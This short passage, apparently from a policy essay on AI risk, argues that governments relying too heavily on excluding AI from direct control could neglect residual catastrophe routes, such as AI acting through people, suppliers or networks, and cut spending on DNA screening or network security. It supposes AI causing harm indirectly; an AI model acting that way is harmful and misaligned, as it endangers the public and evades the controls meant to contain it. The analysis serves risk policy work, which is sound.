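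Governments could also rely on exclusion too much. Perfect exclusion would eliminate the risk of a catastrophe through direct AI control, but AI could still cause one through people, suppliers or networks. If officials then considered the problem solved and cut spending on DNA screening or network security, this remaining risk would rise. The public would be worse off if it rose by more than the risk that exclusion had eliminated.
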